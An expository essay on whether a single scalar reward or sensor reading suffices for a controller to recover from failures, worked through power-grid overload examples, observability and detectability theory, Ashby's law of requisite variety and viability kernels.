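# Scalar Reward and Recovery from Failure in Reinforcement Learning and Control

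## Reward, control and the claim that one number is not enough

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation and chooses an action. It then receives a single number, the reward, which measures how well things are going, and training adjusts the agent to maximize its total reward. Control theory is an older engineering discipline that overlaps with reinforcement learning. It studies how to keep a machine or process where people want it, usually by measuring it and correcting it when it drifts.

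A question shared by reinforcement learning and control is whether a controller can recover from a failure using a single number, or needs a list of numbers, one for each thing that can go wrong. According to the irrecoverability claim, which is the strong form of the second answer, a controller guided by one number will fail to recover from some failures that a better-informed controller could repair.

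### A grid with two overloaded lines

Suppose two transmission lines, A and B, carry power into the same city. Each has a thermal limit, the current above which it overheats. A line's loading is its actual current divided by that limit, so a loading above 1 is an overload. Line A's loading is now 1.2, and line B's is 1.1.

Operators can respond by changing how lines connect at a substation, which redistributes the flow across the network (*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, 2026), or by ordering generators to produce more or less. They have limited time, because a line that stays overloaded may disconnect. The grid benchmark in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) gives each line a counter of how many consecutive steps its loading has been above 1. The counter resets to zero when the loading falls to 1 or below. A line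 whose loading passes a higher, hard threshold disconnects immediately. After the controller acts on a line or substation, it cannot act on the same one again for three steps.

In reinforcement learning, the state is everything about the grid that affects what happens next. It includes the loadings, the present connections and the counters, which matter because two grids with identical loadings have different futures if one is a step away from losing a line. An action is something the controller can do in one step. A policy is a rule that assigns each state an action, or a probability for each available action. The reward might be minus the total overload, so this evening's excesses of 0.2 on A and 0.1 on B would give a reward of −0.3.

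The agent's aim is to maximise the return, the sum of all rewards still to come, with later ones usually counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the third reward from now is multiplied by 0.81. Outcomes are often uncertain, so the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average over what might happen. Because the return includes later rewards, a switching action that worsens an overload now can still be the better choice if it prevents a blackout an hour later.

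In engineering terms, this arrangement is a feedback loop. Sensors measure the grid, the controller compares the measurements with what people want and intervenes, and the sensors measure the result. Cruise control in a car works this way, unlike a heating timer that runs for an hour whatever the temperature. The safe set contains every state that violates no constraint, which here means that every line has a loading of 1 or less. Recovery means returning to the safe set within the time allowed. A state is recoverable if at least one sequence of available actions achieves that. A given controller may still fail to find such a sequence, and the irrecoverability claim is about recoverable states where this happens.

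A scalar reward is a single number at each step. A vector reward is a list of numbers, one for each objective, and this evening's would be (−0.2, −0.1). Any rule that turns the list into one number is a scalarisation, and the commonest is a weighted sum:

$$r = w_A r_A + w_B r_B$$

The weights fix the trade-off between overload on line A and overload on line B. If $w_B$ is twice $w_A$, removing 0.1 of overload from B counts as much as removing 0.2 from A, whatever the condition of either line. Weighted sums are convenient because the return is itself a sum, so weighting the rewards at every step gives the same answer as weighting the totals at the end. A rule such as "keep B's total overload under a ceiling, then minimise A's" can't be applied step by step in this way.

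### The dispute over scalar reward

Most of reinforcement learning assumes that one number is enough to state a goal. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, called this the reward hypothesis, which Taha, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, dates to 2004. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) attributes it jointly to Sutton and Michael Littman. The hypothesis is that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected sum of a scalar signal that the agent receives. Some researchers in the field doubt it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it among the subject's unexamined assumptions, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) set out to specify the conditions under which it holds. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) explains that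 some goals meet these conditions and others do not. The hypothesis does not address what a controller needs to measure during an emergency, only what a number can express.

Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, went further in *Reward is enough* (2021), proposing that intelligence and its associated abilities can all be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that minimises hunger, for example, needs perception to find nuts and memory to find them again. AlphaZero, a program for Go and other board games, learned openings, tactics and endgames from a reward that was zero until the last move and then +1 or −1. Silver and colleagues distinguish their proposal, which is about the abilities that arise from pursuing almost any goal, from the reward hypothesis, which is about representing goals. They discuss multiple objectives only briefly, writing that a scalar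 can represent weighted combinations and that methods built for special cases do not usually generalise. They respond to the worry that a reward signal contains too little information to learn from by saying that an effective agent may draw on other signals in its experience. In their formal set-up, the reward is a "special scalar observation", one part of what the agent receives.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied the same year in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021). They accept that a scalar reward can produce some abilities, such as imitation. But they object that real tasks involve conflicting objectives, and that a weighted sum limits which compromises an agent can find, because some of the best available trade-offs are not optimal under any choice of weights. They add that an agent that has observed only the combined number has no basis for adjusting when priorities change, whereas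 one that learns about each component separately can switch almost at once. They also argue that vector rewards are more general, since a scalar is a vector of length one. Their example closest to recovery is a parrot that gets loose in an automated factory, whose control system has never had to weigh animal safety against human safety, product damage and production. Vamplew and colleagues argue that if the system keeps these objectives separate, it can detect that it is uncertain about the trade-off and defer to a human, or shut down safely if there is time.

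Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recall in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, a shorter version of the argument, that Sutton told them in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". Yet their preferred method also ends with a single score. The agent receives the reward vector, and a utility function inside the agent then turns expected outcomes into something it can rank. A commenter on the forum post *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important in AI Safety Research* pointed out that this could pass for ordinary reinforcement learning with a more complicated objective, except that people can inspect the vector and intervene in real time.

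That seems about right, since an agent that must choose one action has to rank its options in the end. The remaining question is how much information is kept until the choice is made, and who can access it. Vector methods also have drawbacks, which Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge. These methods generally need more computation, and at the time of the post they accounted for less than 1% of reinforcement learning research.

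### The irrecoverability claim as an argument

The exchange was about intelligence at large. Applied to the repair of failures, the case against the scalar becomes an argument with four premises.

1. Different failures need different repairs.
2. A scalar gives some of these failures the same value, or ranks them in a misleading order.
3. A controller that steers by the scalar therefore acts wrongly in at least one of them.
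4. The controller has no other way to learn the difference in time.

So some repairable failures go unrepaired.

"Irrecoverability claim" is a label for an argument with no canonical statement. Its parts are spread across control engineering, multi-objective learning and AI safety, and no founding paper uses that name. The closest match is the "scalar projection trap" described in *SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). *SiLR* studies power grids that start outside the safe set and finds that accepting repairs by their total score can leave the grid stuck before it recovers.

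The two lines show how the premises fit together. Suppose their shared substation allows two rearrangements: L, which reduces A's loading by 0.2 and B's by 0.1, and R, which does the reverse. If A is at 1.2 and B at 1.1 one evening, L brings both lines to exactly 1.0 and the grid is safe. If A is at 1.1 and B at 1.2 on another evening, only R makes the grid safe. The total overload is 0.3 on both evenings, so a controller that receives only the reward of −0.3 cannot distinguish them. If it always picks L, the second evening ends with A at 0.9 and B still overloaded at 1.1.

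Although the reward has improved from −0.3 to −0.1, L would have brought it to zero on the other evening, so a controller with memory can now work out which evening this is. Without restrictions, it would switch to R and recover on the second try. Under the benchmark's rule, however, it cannot act on the substation for three steps. If a line disconnects after three consecutive overloaded steps, B will disconnect before the controller can use what it has learned.

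Each premise can fail. Different failures need different repairs only where no single repair covers them all. If the operators could cut the power flowing into the city until the loading on both lines had fallen by 0.2, that response would work on either evening and the controller would not have to distinguish between them, but some customers would lose power. Safe shutdown is the general form of this response, and it is available to factories more often than to aircraft.

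The second premise holds for many scores in use. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) summarises overloads as the fraction of lines above their limits, which is the same on both evenings. When a language model's answer has to pass several automatic checks, a common reward is the share it passes. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) points out that two answers that pass different checks then get the same reward if they pass the same number. Unequal weights still allow such ties. If A has twice the weight of B, the two evenings score −0.5 and −0.4, but the original evening then has the same score as one with A at 1.1 and B at 1.3.

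A reward that ranks states misleadingly can do more damage than one that ties them. Suppose the hard threshold is 1.25 and an action would move the loadings of lines A and B from 1.2 and 1.1 to 0.9 and 1.28. The total overload falls from 0.30 to 0.28, so the immediate reward improves, but line B disconnects immediately. Defenders of scalar reward can fairly reply that the agent maximises the return, and if losing a line leads to heavy penalties later, the action's return is low even though its first reward is attractive. The problem is therefore much more serious for controllers that act on the current score than for those that have learned to look ahead.

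A controller that receives the same number on both evenings cannot reliably make the right repair on each, although by tossing a coin it could do so half the time. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which concerns the training of language models with automatic checkers, includes a related formal statement that if two cases produce the same feedback records, the controlled trajectory is the same in both.

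The argument depends mostly on the last premise, that the controller has no other way to learn the difference in time. This was assumed in the example, but real grid controllers usually have other sources of information. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026), the agent observes the loading of every line, along with generator outputs, demand and the current topology. Its reward penalises overloads and grid collapse, but the agent does not need the reward to find out which line is overloaded.

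### Four jobs for a single number

Whether the argument holds depends on where the system uses the number. The number can have four roles, and people who argue about "scalar reward" often have different ones in mind.

A number can be the controller's only sensor, so that the controller learns nothing else about the world while it acts. The controller that cannot tell the two evenings apart is in this situation, as is a night-shift operator who has one overall health score to watch and no other screen. All four premises can hold here, and the claim that one number is not enough is at its strongest.

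The scalar reward can also define the goal, meaning which behaviour counts as good, and the controller may never read it during operation. The shared total of −0.3 does no harm in this role because a full description of the state distinguishes the two evenings. When the reward is minus total overload, the best policy picks L on one evening and R on the other, as the operators want. The claim that one number is not enough would hold for this role only if people wanted some pattern of recovery that no reward function can express.

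A gate is a runtime test that accepts or rejects each proposed action before it takes effect. Even if the agent sees everything and proposes a sound repair, a gate that compares total scores can reject the repair because it lacks the agent's information. It can also accept the action that reduces overload by 0.02 but loses line B. Looking ahead does not help if the gate only compares the state before the action with the state after it. Zhou and colleagues test such gates on simulated grids.

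Finally, a number can be the training signal, which shapes the policy before it is used. Suppose an agent sees both loadings and practises on many evenings. When the loadings start at 1.2 and 1.1, L earns a reward of 0 and R earns −0.1, and when the loadings are swapped, the rewards are swapped too. The reward doesn't identify a line, but the agent can still learn which rearrangement suits which evening, because it can distinguish the evenings by their loadings and needs the reward only to mark success. So the scalar that made recovery impossible when used as a sensor is adequate as a training signal. The remaining question is how long the agent takes to learn good repairs when very different partial failures earn the same reward.

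One system can use several signals. The shielded grid controller observes a vector of measurements, is trained with a scalar signal, and leaves the safety constraints to a separate check at runtime. It makes little sense to ask whether "the reward" of such a system contains enough information for recovery without specifying whether that reward is meant for sensing, training or enforcing safety constraints.

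### What a failure can take away

"Irrecoverable" is also ambiguous. A system may fail to recover because it has no information about the failure, because it has no physical way back, or because people can no longer correct its goal. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires, among other things, a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, and the ability to set and reset goals. Each of these can fail while the others still work.

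If sensing breaks, the controller can still carry out the right repair, but it lacks the information about the failure needed to identify that repair. More or better measurements fix this, so this is the loss that the four premises describe most directly.

When recovery is physically impossible, as when a transformer has burnt out and there is no spare, a reward made up of a hundred numbers is as useless as a single number. Control theorists use reachability analysis to work out which states a system can still get to from its current one. *Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) counts this among the tools that researchers should bring to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. A poor signal can still indirectly cause the loss of a way back. The mirror-image evening began in a recoverable state, but a wrong guess made recovery impossible for the three steps that mattered.

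Correcting the goal is up to the people in charge. Suppose the grid works exactly as its reward prescribes, and the operators then discover that line B feeds a hospital and should have had far more weight from the start. No sensor or switch has failed, but the operators need a way to change the objective and have the controller follow the new one. A scalar reward does not rule this out. The later "Era of Experience" proposal, as quoted in the post *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, has a neural network take in the agent's interactions with its user and environment and produce a scalar reward that changes with the user's goal. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley object that an agent that receives only the combined number has to learn a new policy each time the number's meaning changes, and performs below its best until it has done so.

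## When a single number hides which repair is needed

The irrecoverability claim can be proved when the number is the controller's only sensor. Suppose a grid controller knows exactly how the network behaves, remembers everything it has done and has unlimited time to compute, but receives only the total overload, measured in percentage points above each line's limit. In the state (10, 0), line A has a loading of 1.10 and line B has a loading of 0.80. In the state (0, 10), the loadings are reversed, but the total is still 10.

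The controller has two switching actions. One moves ten points of loading from A to B, and the other moves ten points from B to A. Suppose a line disconnects at once if its loading passes 1.15. In the state (10, 0), moving load from A to B leaves the lines at 1.00 and 0.90, which is safe. In the state (0, 10), the same action leaves them at 0.70 and 1.20, so B disconnects. In each state, exactly one action works and the other disconnects a line.

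### The bound of one half

Let the two states be equally likely. The controller has the same information in both, so it has to choose in the same way in both, although it may choose at random. If it relieves A with probability $p$, it succeeds with probability $p$ in the first state and $1-p$ in the second. Its average success is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

whatever the value of $p$. Favouring one line only moves successes from one state to the other.

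The general proof is hardly longer. Let $S_1$ be the set of action sequences that achieve recovery from the first state in time, and $S_2$ the corresponding set for the second. Suppose that no sequence belongs to both sets, and that any given sequence of actions produces the same signals in both states until it is too late to change course. The controller's choices depend only on those signals and on its own coin tosses, so each sequence has the same probability in both states. Because the sets do not overlap, $P(S_1) + P(S_2) \le 1$, and therefore

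$$\tfrac{1}{2}P(S_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(S_2) \le \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

If the states are not equally likely, the bound is the probability of the more likely one. If A is the overloaded line nine times in ten, a controller that always relieves A succeeds at that rate and fails whenever the overloaded line is B.

More computation does not raise the bound. *LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026) proves a version of this result for language models. If two equally likely tasks look identical to the system but have opposite correct answers, its average accuracy is at most one half, however long it reasons. Only a change that separates the tasks, such as a new observation, can raise that limit. *Equilibrium decisions under partial observation* (Ghoroghi, Rezgui and Ghaemi, 2026) gives a related result for estimating a hidden quantity from a reading. The smallest possible worst-case error is half the range of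 values consistent with that reading. In the grid, A's overload minus B's is 10 in one state and −10 in the other, so the best estimate is zero, which is off by 10 in both states.

How much the controller loses depends on how different the repairs are. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, measures the loss by normalised regret, the share of the best achievable success rate that a policy gives up. For a choice between two actions with success probabilities $u_L$ and $u_R$, the regret is

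$$\delta = w \cdot \frac{|u_L - u_R|}{\max\{u_L, u_R\}}$$

where $w$ is the probability of choosing the worse action. If the right repair always works and the wrong one never does, a controller that cannot distinguish the two states has an average regret of one half. If the right repair works 90% of the time and the wrong one 60%, its average regret is only one sixth.

### Shared repairs and Ashby's law

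A controller only has to find a repair that works, not identify the failure. An exercise in W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) shows the difference. A butler expects one of three guests. Mr. A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs. B only gin or brandy, and Mr. C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar contains whisky, gin and sherry. Sherry suits both men, so the butler only needs to know whether the guest is Mrs. B. If he had to pour before seeing the guest, and all three were equally likely, sherry would be right two times in three.

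Ashby's best-known result, the law of requisite variety, concerns how many responses a regulator needs. He presents it as a game in which the disturbance picks a row of a table, and the regulator sees the row and picks a column. The entry where they meet is the outcome. Suppose no column contains the same outcome twice. To keep the outcome constant, the regulator has to use a new column for every row. Once it has used every column, the next row forces a new outcome. With $r$ rows and $c$ columns, there are at least $r/c$ different outcomes, so a regulator with three moves that faces nine disturbances has to accept at least three different outcomes.

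People often cite the law as a demand for more actions, but the grid controller already has two actions for two states. Its difficulty appears in Ashby's second version of the law, which uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

$$H(E) \ge H(D) + H_D(R) - H(R)$$

Here $E$ is the outcome, $D$ the disturbance and $R$ the regulator's move, and $H_D(R)$ is the uncertainty about the move once the disturbance is known. Two equally likely overloads carry one bit of uncertainty. If the controller always matches its action to the overloaded line, $H_D(R)$ is 0 and $H(R)$ is 1, so the uncertainty in the outcome can fall to zero. If it chooses by coin toss, $H_D(R)$ and $H(R)$ are both 1, and the outcome still has the full bit of uncertainty. The same is true in Ashby's exercise about a skidding car, where the tail slides left or right and the driver can steer left or right. A driver who knew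 only how badly the car was skidding could steer either way but wouldn't know which way to steer.

Touchette and Lloyd show in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* that each bit a controller gathers about a system can lower the system's entropy by at most one bit beyond what the controller could achieve without information. In their example, a system is in state 0 or 1, and the controller can either leave it alone or flip it. The controller cannot reduce the uncertainty without information, but one bit is enough to remove it completely. If the controller also has an action that sends both states to the same state, it needs no information. On the grid, cutting the city's power is such an action.

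For the same reason, a regulator can sometimes manage with fewer responses than there are disturbances. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* points out that the popular version of the law, which rules this out, ignores buffering, meaning anything that absorbs disturbances passively. The bacterium in its example can only increase or decrease its rate of random movement, yet it usually finds food and escapes poison because it can keep trying.

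### When a wrong first try is harmless

Suppose the operators replace the switching actions with two new ones. The first lowers only line A's loading, by ten points, and the second does the same for line B. The controller tries the first action, and if the total stays at 10 instead of dropping to 0, which would mean the grid is safe, it tries the second. It now recovers every time, in at most two steps, with the same scalar sensor and the same first reading. The bound no longer applies because the first action makes the signal histories differ.

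The controller needs either some memory or some randomness. A rule that always relieves A when the total is 10 would never recover from (0, 10). The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (1996) describes a robot that is looking for a printer and can end up in either of two places that look like the same hall but require different actions. Any fixed rule that responds only to the current view takes infinitely many steps on average. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) describes a similar problem, in which an agent reaches its target with probability 1 if it either remembers a little or randomises. A grid controller that tosses a fresh coin at every step would fail $k$ times in a row with probability $2^{-k}$.

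Time limits restore part of the bound. Suppose one of $n$ lines is overloaded, each line needs its own repair, and the controller has time for $k$ tries. It succeeds with probability at most $k/n$, because each failed try rules out only one line. But if the controller could lower the first line's loading by one point, the second's by two and the third's by three, all at once, the drop in the total would identify the overloaded line from a single reading. The number of tries needed therefore depends on the available actions and the precision of the sensor as well as on the number of possible failures.

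Diagnosis can also use up the interventions needed for the repair, leaving a controller that has identified the right repair unable to carry it out. *From Trace to Fix* (2026) measures this in AI agents that must recover from faults within a fixed budget of interventions. With a budget of four, a method that always sought the most informative next step resolved 8 of 24 cases. When the same method reserved enough of the budget to finish the repair, it resolved 16. A more elaborate planner also resolved 16, so the reserve explains the improvement, although 24 cases is a small sample.

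Probing a system to find the cause of a failure can itself be dangerous. *Skill2Env* (2026) uses a set of patterns to build recovery tests for AI agents. In one pattern, several causes produce the same symptom, and the agent is given probes to tell them apart. In another, inspecting the fault alters short-lived evidence, so the agent must save a copy first. Ashby's extreme case is an enemy mine that explodes while someone is investigating it, leaving the system in a state it can't return from.

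A controller has at most a one-half chance of choosing a repair that works when two equally likely states give the same signal, no repair works for both, and the controller has no safe way to tell them apart in time.

### What the history of one reading can reveal

A controller can also learn by waiting, because different failures may develop differently. Control theory has an exact account of when this works. The simplest case is a linear system:

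$$\dot{x} = Ax + Bu, \qquad y = Cx$$

The letters $A$ and $B$ are now matrices, not transmission lines. The list $x$ holds the system's $n$ deviations from where engineers want it to be, and $\dot{x}$ is their rate of change. The controls are $u$, and the sensor readings are $y$. $A$ describes how the deviations change on their own, $B$ describes how the controls affect them, and $C$ describes which combinations of them the sensors measure. With a single sensor, $y$ is one weighted sum of the deviations.

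A system is observable if a finite record of its output is enough to work out its initial state, whatever that state was. Lehigh University's *State Space Control* gives the standard test, which stacks the rows

$$\mathcal{O} = \begin{bmatrix} C \\ CA \\ \vdots \\ CA^{n-1} \end{bmatrix}$$

and checks whether this matrix has full rank, which here means rank $n$. The test works because the first reading gives the value of $Cx$, its rate of change gives $CAx$, the rate of change of that gives $CA^2x$, and so on. Each is an equation in the $n$ unknown deviations. Full rank means that $n$ of the equations are independent, which is enough to solve for all the unknowns.

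Take two deviations that grow on their own at rates $a$ and $b$, and a sensor that reads only their sum:

$$\dot{x}_1 = a x_1, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = b x_2, \qquad y = x_1 + x_2, \qquad \mathcal{O} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ a & b \end{bmatrix}$$

The determinant of $\mathcal{O}$ is $b - a$, so the system is observable exactly when the growth rates differ.

Suppose both rates are 1 and the system starts at (1, −1). After time $t$ the deviations are $e^t$ and $-e^t$. By $t = 3$ each is about 20 in size, but the sensor has read zero throughout. Storing past readings does not help, because they are all zero. Probing does not help either, because the controller's inputs change the sum in a predictable way, and subtracting their effect leaves zero again. Probing did help with the total overload, because that number counts only loading above the limit, so lowering A's loading changed it only if A was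 overloaded.

The bound of one half applies here too. If the system is equally likely to start at (1, −1) or (−1, 1), the controller receives the same readings in both cases, so it applies the same inputs, or the same random mixture of inputs. The difference between the two trajectories starts at (2, −2) and grows as $e^t$ whatever those inputs are, so at most one of the two can stay bounded.

Now let the rates be 1 and 2. Starting from (1, −1), the sum is $e^t - e^{2t}$. It begins at zero but immediately starts to fall at a rate of 1, and the controller can solve for both deviations:

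$$x_1 = \frac{b\,y - \dot{y}}{b-a} = \frac{0+1}{1} = 1, \qquad x_2 = \frac{\dot{y} - a\,y}{b-a} = \frac{-1-0}{1} = -1$$

One scalar sensor has revealed two numbers, because the controller kept the history and knew the growth rates.

In practice, engineers avoid differentiating a noisy reading and use an observer, a simulation of the system that runs inside the controller. It corrects its estimate $\hat{x}$ whenever the real reading departs from the simulated one:

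$$\dot{\hat{x}} = A\hat{x} + Bu + L(y - C\hat{x})$$

The matrix $A - LC$ then determines how the estimation error changes over time, and the engineer chooses $L$ to make the error decay. *Feedback Stabilization* (Frazzoli, 2011) states that engineers can choose the decay rates freely if and only if the system is observable, and that they can design the observer and the controller independently. In the example, decay rates of 1 and 2 require setting the two entries of $L$ to −6 and 12. If the growth rates were 1 and 1.01, the system would still pass the rank test, but the same decay rates would require entries of −600 and about 605. These entries would also multiply any noise in the reading. With a real sensor, it is therefore very hard to distinguish two failures that develop almost identically, even though it is possible in theory.

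### When a controller can do without the full state

Observability asks for more than recovery needs. If a hidden deviation shrinks to zero on its own, the controller can ignore it. A system is detectable if everything its sensors miss dies away in this manner. Formally, as in University of Bath's *Stabilizability and detectability*, some matrix $L$ must make $A - LC$ stable, meaning that every deviation governed by it decays to zero. The corresponding rank test, which the lecture slides *Stabilizability & Detectability* give, is

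$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{bmatrix} A - \lambda I \\ C \end{bmatrix} = n \quad \text{for every complex } \lambda \text{ with } \operatorname{Re}(\lambda) \ge 0.$$

A system is detectable if every pattern of deviation that persists or grows shows up in the sensor readings. When both deviations grow at the same rate, the pattern (1, −1) grows without showing up, so the system is not detectable. If both shrank at the same rate instead, (1, −1) would still not show up, but the system would be detectable because the pattern would fade.

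The matching condition on the controls is stabilisability, which means that every deviation the controls cannot influence dies away by itself. In the University of Bath's example, one deviation grows but responds to the control, and another does not respond but shrinks. The control cannot steer the second to a chosen value, but it can make the whole system settle by counteracting the first.

According to Texas A&M University's *State Feedback and Observers II*, a controller that receives only $y$ can stabilise a linear system if and only if the system is both stabilisable and detectable. This theorem does not set a required number of sensors. One scalar reading is enough for some systems with hundreds of deviations, but even fifty readings are too few if they all miss a growing pattern.

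This result counts against the claim that one number is never enough, and it makes the true part of the claim precise. However, the theorem assumes that the system is linear, the engineers know the matrices, and the controls have no limits. It also guarantees only that deviations eventually vanish, while a grid controller may have just three steps to act before a line disconnects.

### Finding a direction by small experiments

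An observer relies on a model of the system. Without one, a controller can still use a scalar by making small changes to its settings and checking whether the number improves. In the simplest method, finite differences, the controller takes a reading, changes one setting by a small amount $h$ and takes another reading. The difference between the readings, divided by $h$, estimates the slope with respect to that setting. Repeating this for every setting estimates the gradient, the list of slopes that shows which combination of changes improves the number fastest. Lowering A's loading by one point would be enough to distinguish the states (10, 0) and (0, 10), because the total would fall to 9 in the first and stay at 10 in the second.

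Extremum seeking does the same thing continuously. *Extremum Seeking Control* (2026) explains the basic scheme for a single setting $\theta$ and an unknown quantity with its best value at $\theta^*$:

$$f(\theta) = f^* + \frac{f''}{2}(\theta - \theta^*)^2$$

The controller adds a small wave to its current estimate, so that $\theta = \hat{\theta} + a\sin(\omega t)$, and multiplies the resulting reading by $\sin(\omega t)$. If the estimate is on a slope, the reading rises and falls in step with the wave or exactly against it. Over a full cycle, with the estimate nearly still, the product averages to

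$$\frac{a}{2}\,f''\,(\hat{\theta} - \theta^*),$$

which is proportional to the slope, and the other terms cancel. The controller then moves $\hat{\theta}$ in the direction that improves the reading. It never needs to know $f^*$, $f''$ or $\theta^*$.

With $n$ settings, simple finite differences take $n+1$ readings for each estimate of the gradient, so 100 settings take 101 readings. Changing all the settings at once in a random direction takes only two readings, but it gives the slope in that direction alone. With 100 settings, a random direction captures on average 1% of the gradient's squared length. Extremum seeking can vary all the settings at the same time by giving each its own frequency, but the controller then has to measure for long enough to separate the frequencies. This takes longer when more frequencies are packed into a given range.

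The delay can be large even with two settings. In a simulation in *Gradient- and Newton-Based Unit Vector Extremum Seeking Control* (2025), the two gradient estimates settled after about 400 and 600 seconds, which is over 400 cycles of each wave. A second method, which also estimates the curvature, was faster. These times depend on the tuning and are not a general limit, but a long delay is a problem for recovery because the failure has to stay roughly the same, and stay repairable, while the controller experiments. The method also works only if small changes produce measurable differences. A substation switch is either open or closed, so the controller can't try a small change to it.

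### Packing two numbers into one

One number can convey both overloads, so "one number is not enough" is false if read literally. If overloads are whole numbers from 0 to 99, a meter can report $100a + b$, where $a$ is the overload on line A and $b$ the overload on line B. The state (10, 0) becomes 1000 and (0, 10) becomes 10. The controller can recover both overloads from the digits, so the bound of one half does not apply.

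Although the packed number preserves both overload values, it is a poor score. The state (10, 0) becomes 1000 and (9, 99) becomes 999, so a controller that minimizes the number will let B's overload rise by 99 points to reduce A's by one. Putting B first would cause the opposite mistake.

Packing is also fragile. A 1% error in a reading of 1000 is 10, enough to change B's reported overload from 0 to 10. Averages can mislead too. The average of 1000 and 10 is 505, which a controller would decode as an overload of 5 on each line, a state that never occurred. More digits would not solve this for quantities that vary continuously. A standard theorem of topology shows that no continuous function assigns a different number to every point of a plane, so in every lossless packing, some tiny changes in the overloads make the number jump.

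A single number can hide which repair is needed only if it gives different states the same value, as totals, averages and counts do. Such numbers are common because people want scores that vary smoothly and rank outcomes sensibly, and a number packed with enough detail to identify every state does neither.

### The agent usually sees more than its reward

The main objection to applying any of this to reinforcement learning is that the reward is rarely the agent's only sensor. The standard formalism treats rewards and observations separately. In *Perseus* (2011), on planning with incomplete information, the reward defines the task, and an observation model relates the hidden state to what the agent senses. The histories in Nayebi's theorems contain observations and actions but no rewards. Many trained policies also take only observations as input, so removing the reward after training would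 not change their actions.

The objection is correct. For any agent that observes what distinguishes the failures, the argument's fourth premise, that the controller has no other way to learn the difference in time, is false. Defenders of the claim can reply that real agents often have incomplete observations. In what is usually called perceptual aliasing, different situations look the same to the agent's sensors but require different actions. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) illustrates this with two dark rooms that the agent cannot tell apart, one containing a treasure and the other a tiger. But this reply gives up much of the original claim, because the fault lies in the observations. Replacing the scalar reward with a vector would help only if one of its entries differed between the two rooms, and lighting the rooms would work equally well.

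The scalar itself is the problem in one situation, when the people or instruments that judge the outcome have information that the agent lacks. Suppose the agent sees the current in each line but not the weather, and hot, still air lowers one line's thermal limit so far that the line overheats at a normal current. The operators' equipment has the true limits and computes the overload on each line, but it sends the agent only the total. The agent's observations and reward are then the same whichever line is overheating. Engineers could fix this either by sending the separate overloads as a vector reward or by adding the limits to the agent's observations.

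AI agents that use software tools are often in a similar position. *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?* (2026) examines the errors returned under the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets AI models call outside tools. It distinguishes between knowing that a call failed, which general response to choose, what caused the failure, which component to repair, how to carry out the repair, and whether and when it is safe to try again. An error can supply a later item on this list without supplying all the earlier ones. For example, a rate-limit error may specify how long to wait without supplying a corrected request. A pass-or-fail reward would convey only that the call failed, but an agent may find the rest in the error message or elsewhere.

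Agents seem to recover more often when they have better evidence about a failure, though that evidence often is not enough. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) studied language-model agents that had failed a task and were given a different execution interface. It recorded whether the model could see the failure, whether the signal identified a permitted correction, and whether the agent could repair the error without starting again. The new interface rescued 23.4% of the 1,397 failures that met all three conditions, compared with 9.5% of the 10,592 where the log showed no visible failure. The two groups may also have differed in difficulty, so the gap does not measure the effect of information alone.

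## When no signal could bring the system back

The irrecoverability claim applies only to recoverable states, so testing it requires a way to distinguish them from states that no controller could recover from, however much information it had.

### Working backwards from the safe set

An absorbing state is one the system can never leave. One state is reachable from another if some sequence of actions leads to it. In *The Method of Characteristics Revisited*, Aubin (2018) asks how a system inside a set of acceptable states can stay there for as long as possible, and how a system outside the set can return as soon as possible.

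The first question leads to the viability kernel, which contains every state from which at least one course of action keeps the system in the set forever. The second leads to the capture basin, which contains every state from which at least one course of action reaches the set in finite time. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) defines both for systems with controls. Aubin also defines a capture basin with a deadline, which for the safe set is the set of recoverable states.

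Suppose a small grid has seven states, and at each step the controller can relieve line A or line B. The table gives the total overload in each state and the state that follows each action.

| Present state | Total overload | After relieving A | After relieving B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | Normal | Normal |
| Surge coming | 0 | Both overloaded | Both overloaded |
| A overloaded | 10 | Normal | Blackout |
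| B overloaded | 10 | Blackout | Normal |
| Both overloaded | 20 | B overloaded | A overloaded |
| Cascade | 40 | Blackout | Blackout |
| Blackout | 0 | Blackout | Blackout |

Normal and Surge coming are the safe states. The trimming method in *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) finds their viability kernel by deleting every state that has no action leading back into the set, and repeating until nothing changes. Both actions from Surge coming lead out of the set, so it is deleted, which leaves Normal as the only state in the kernel.

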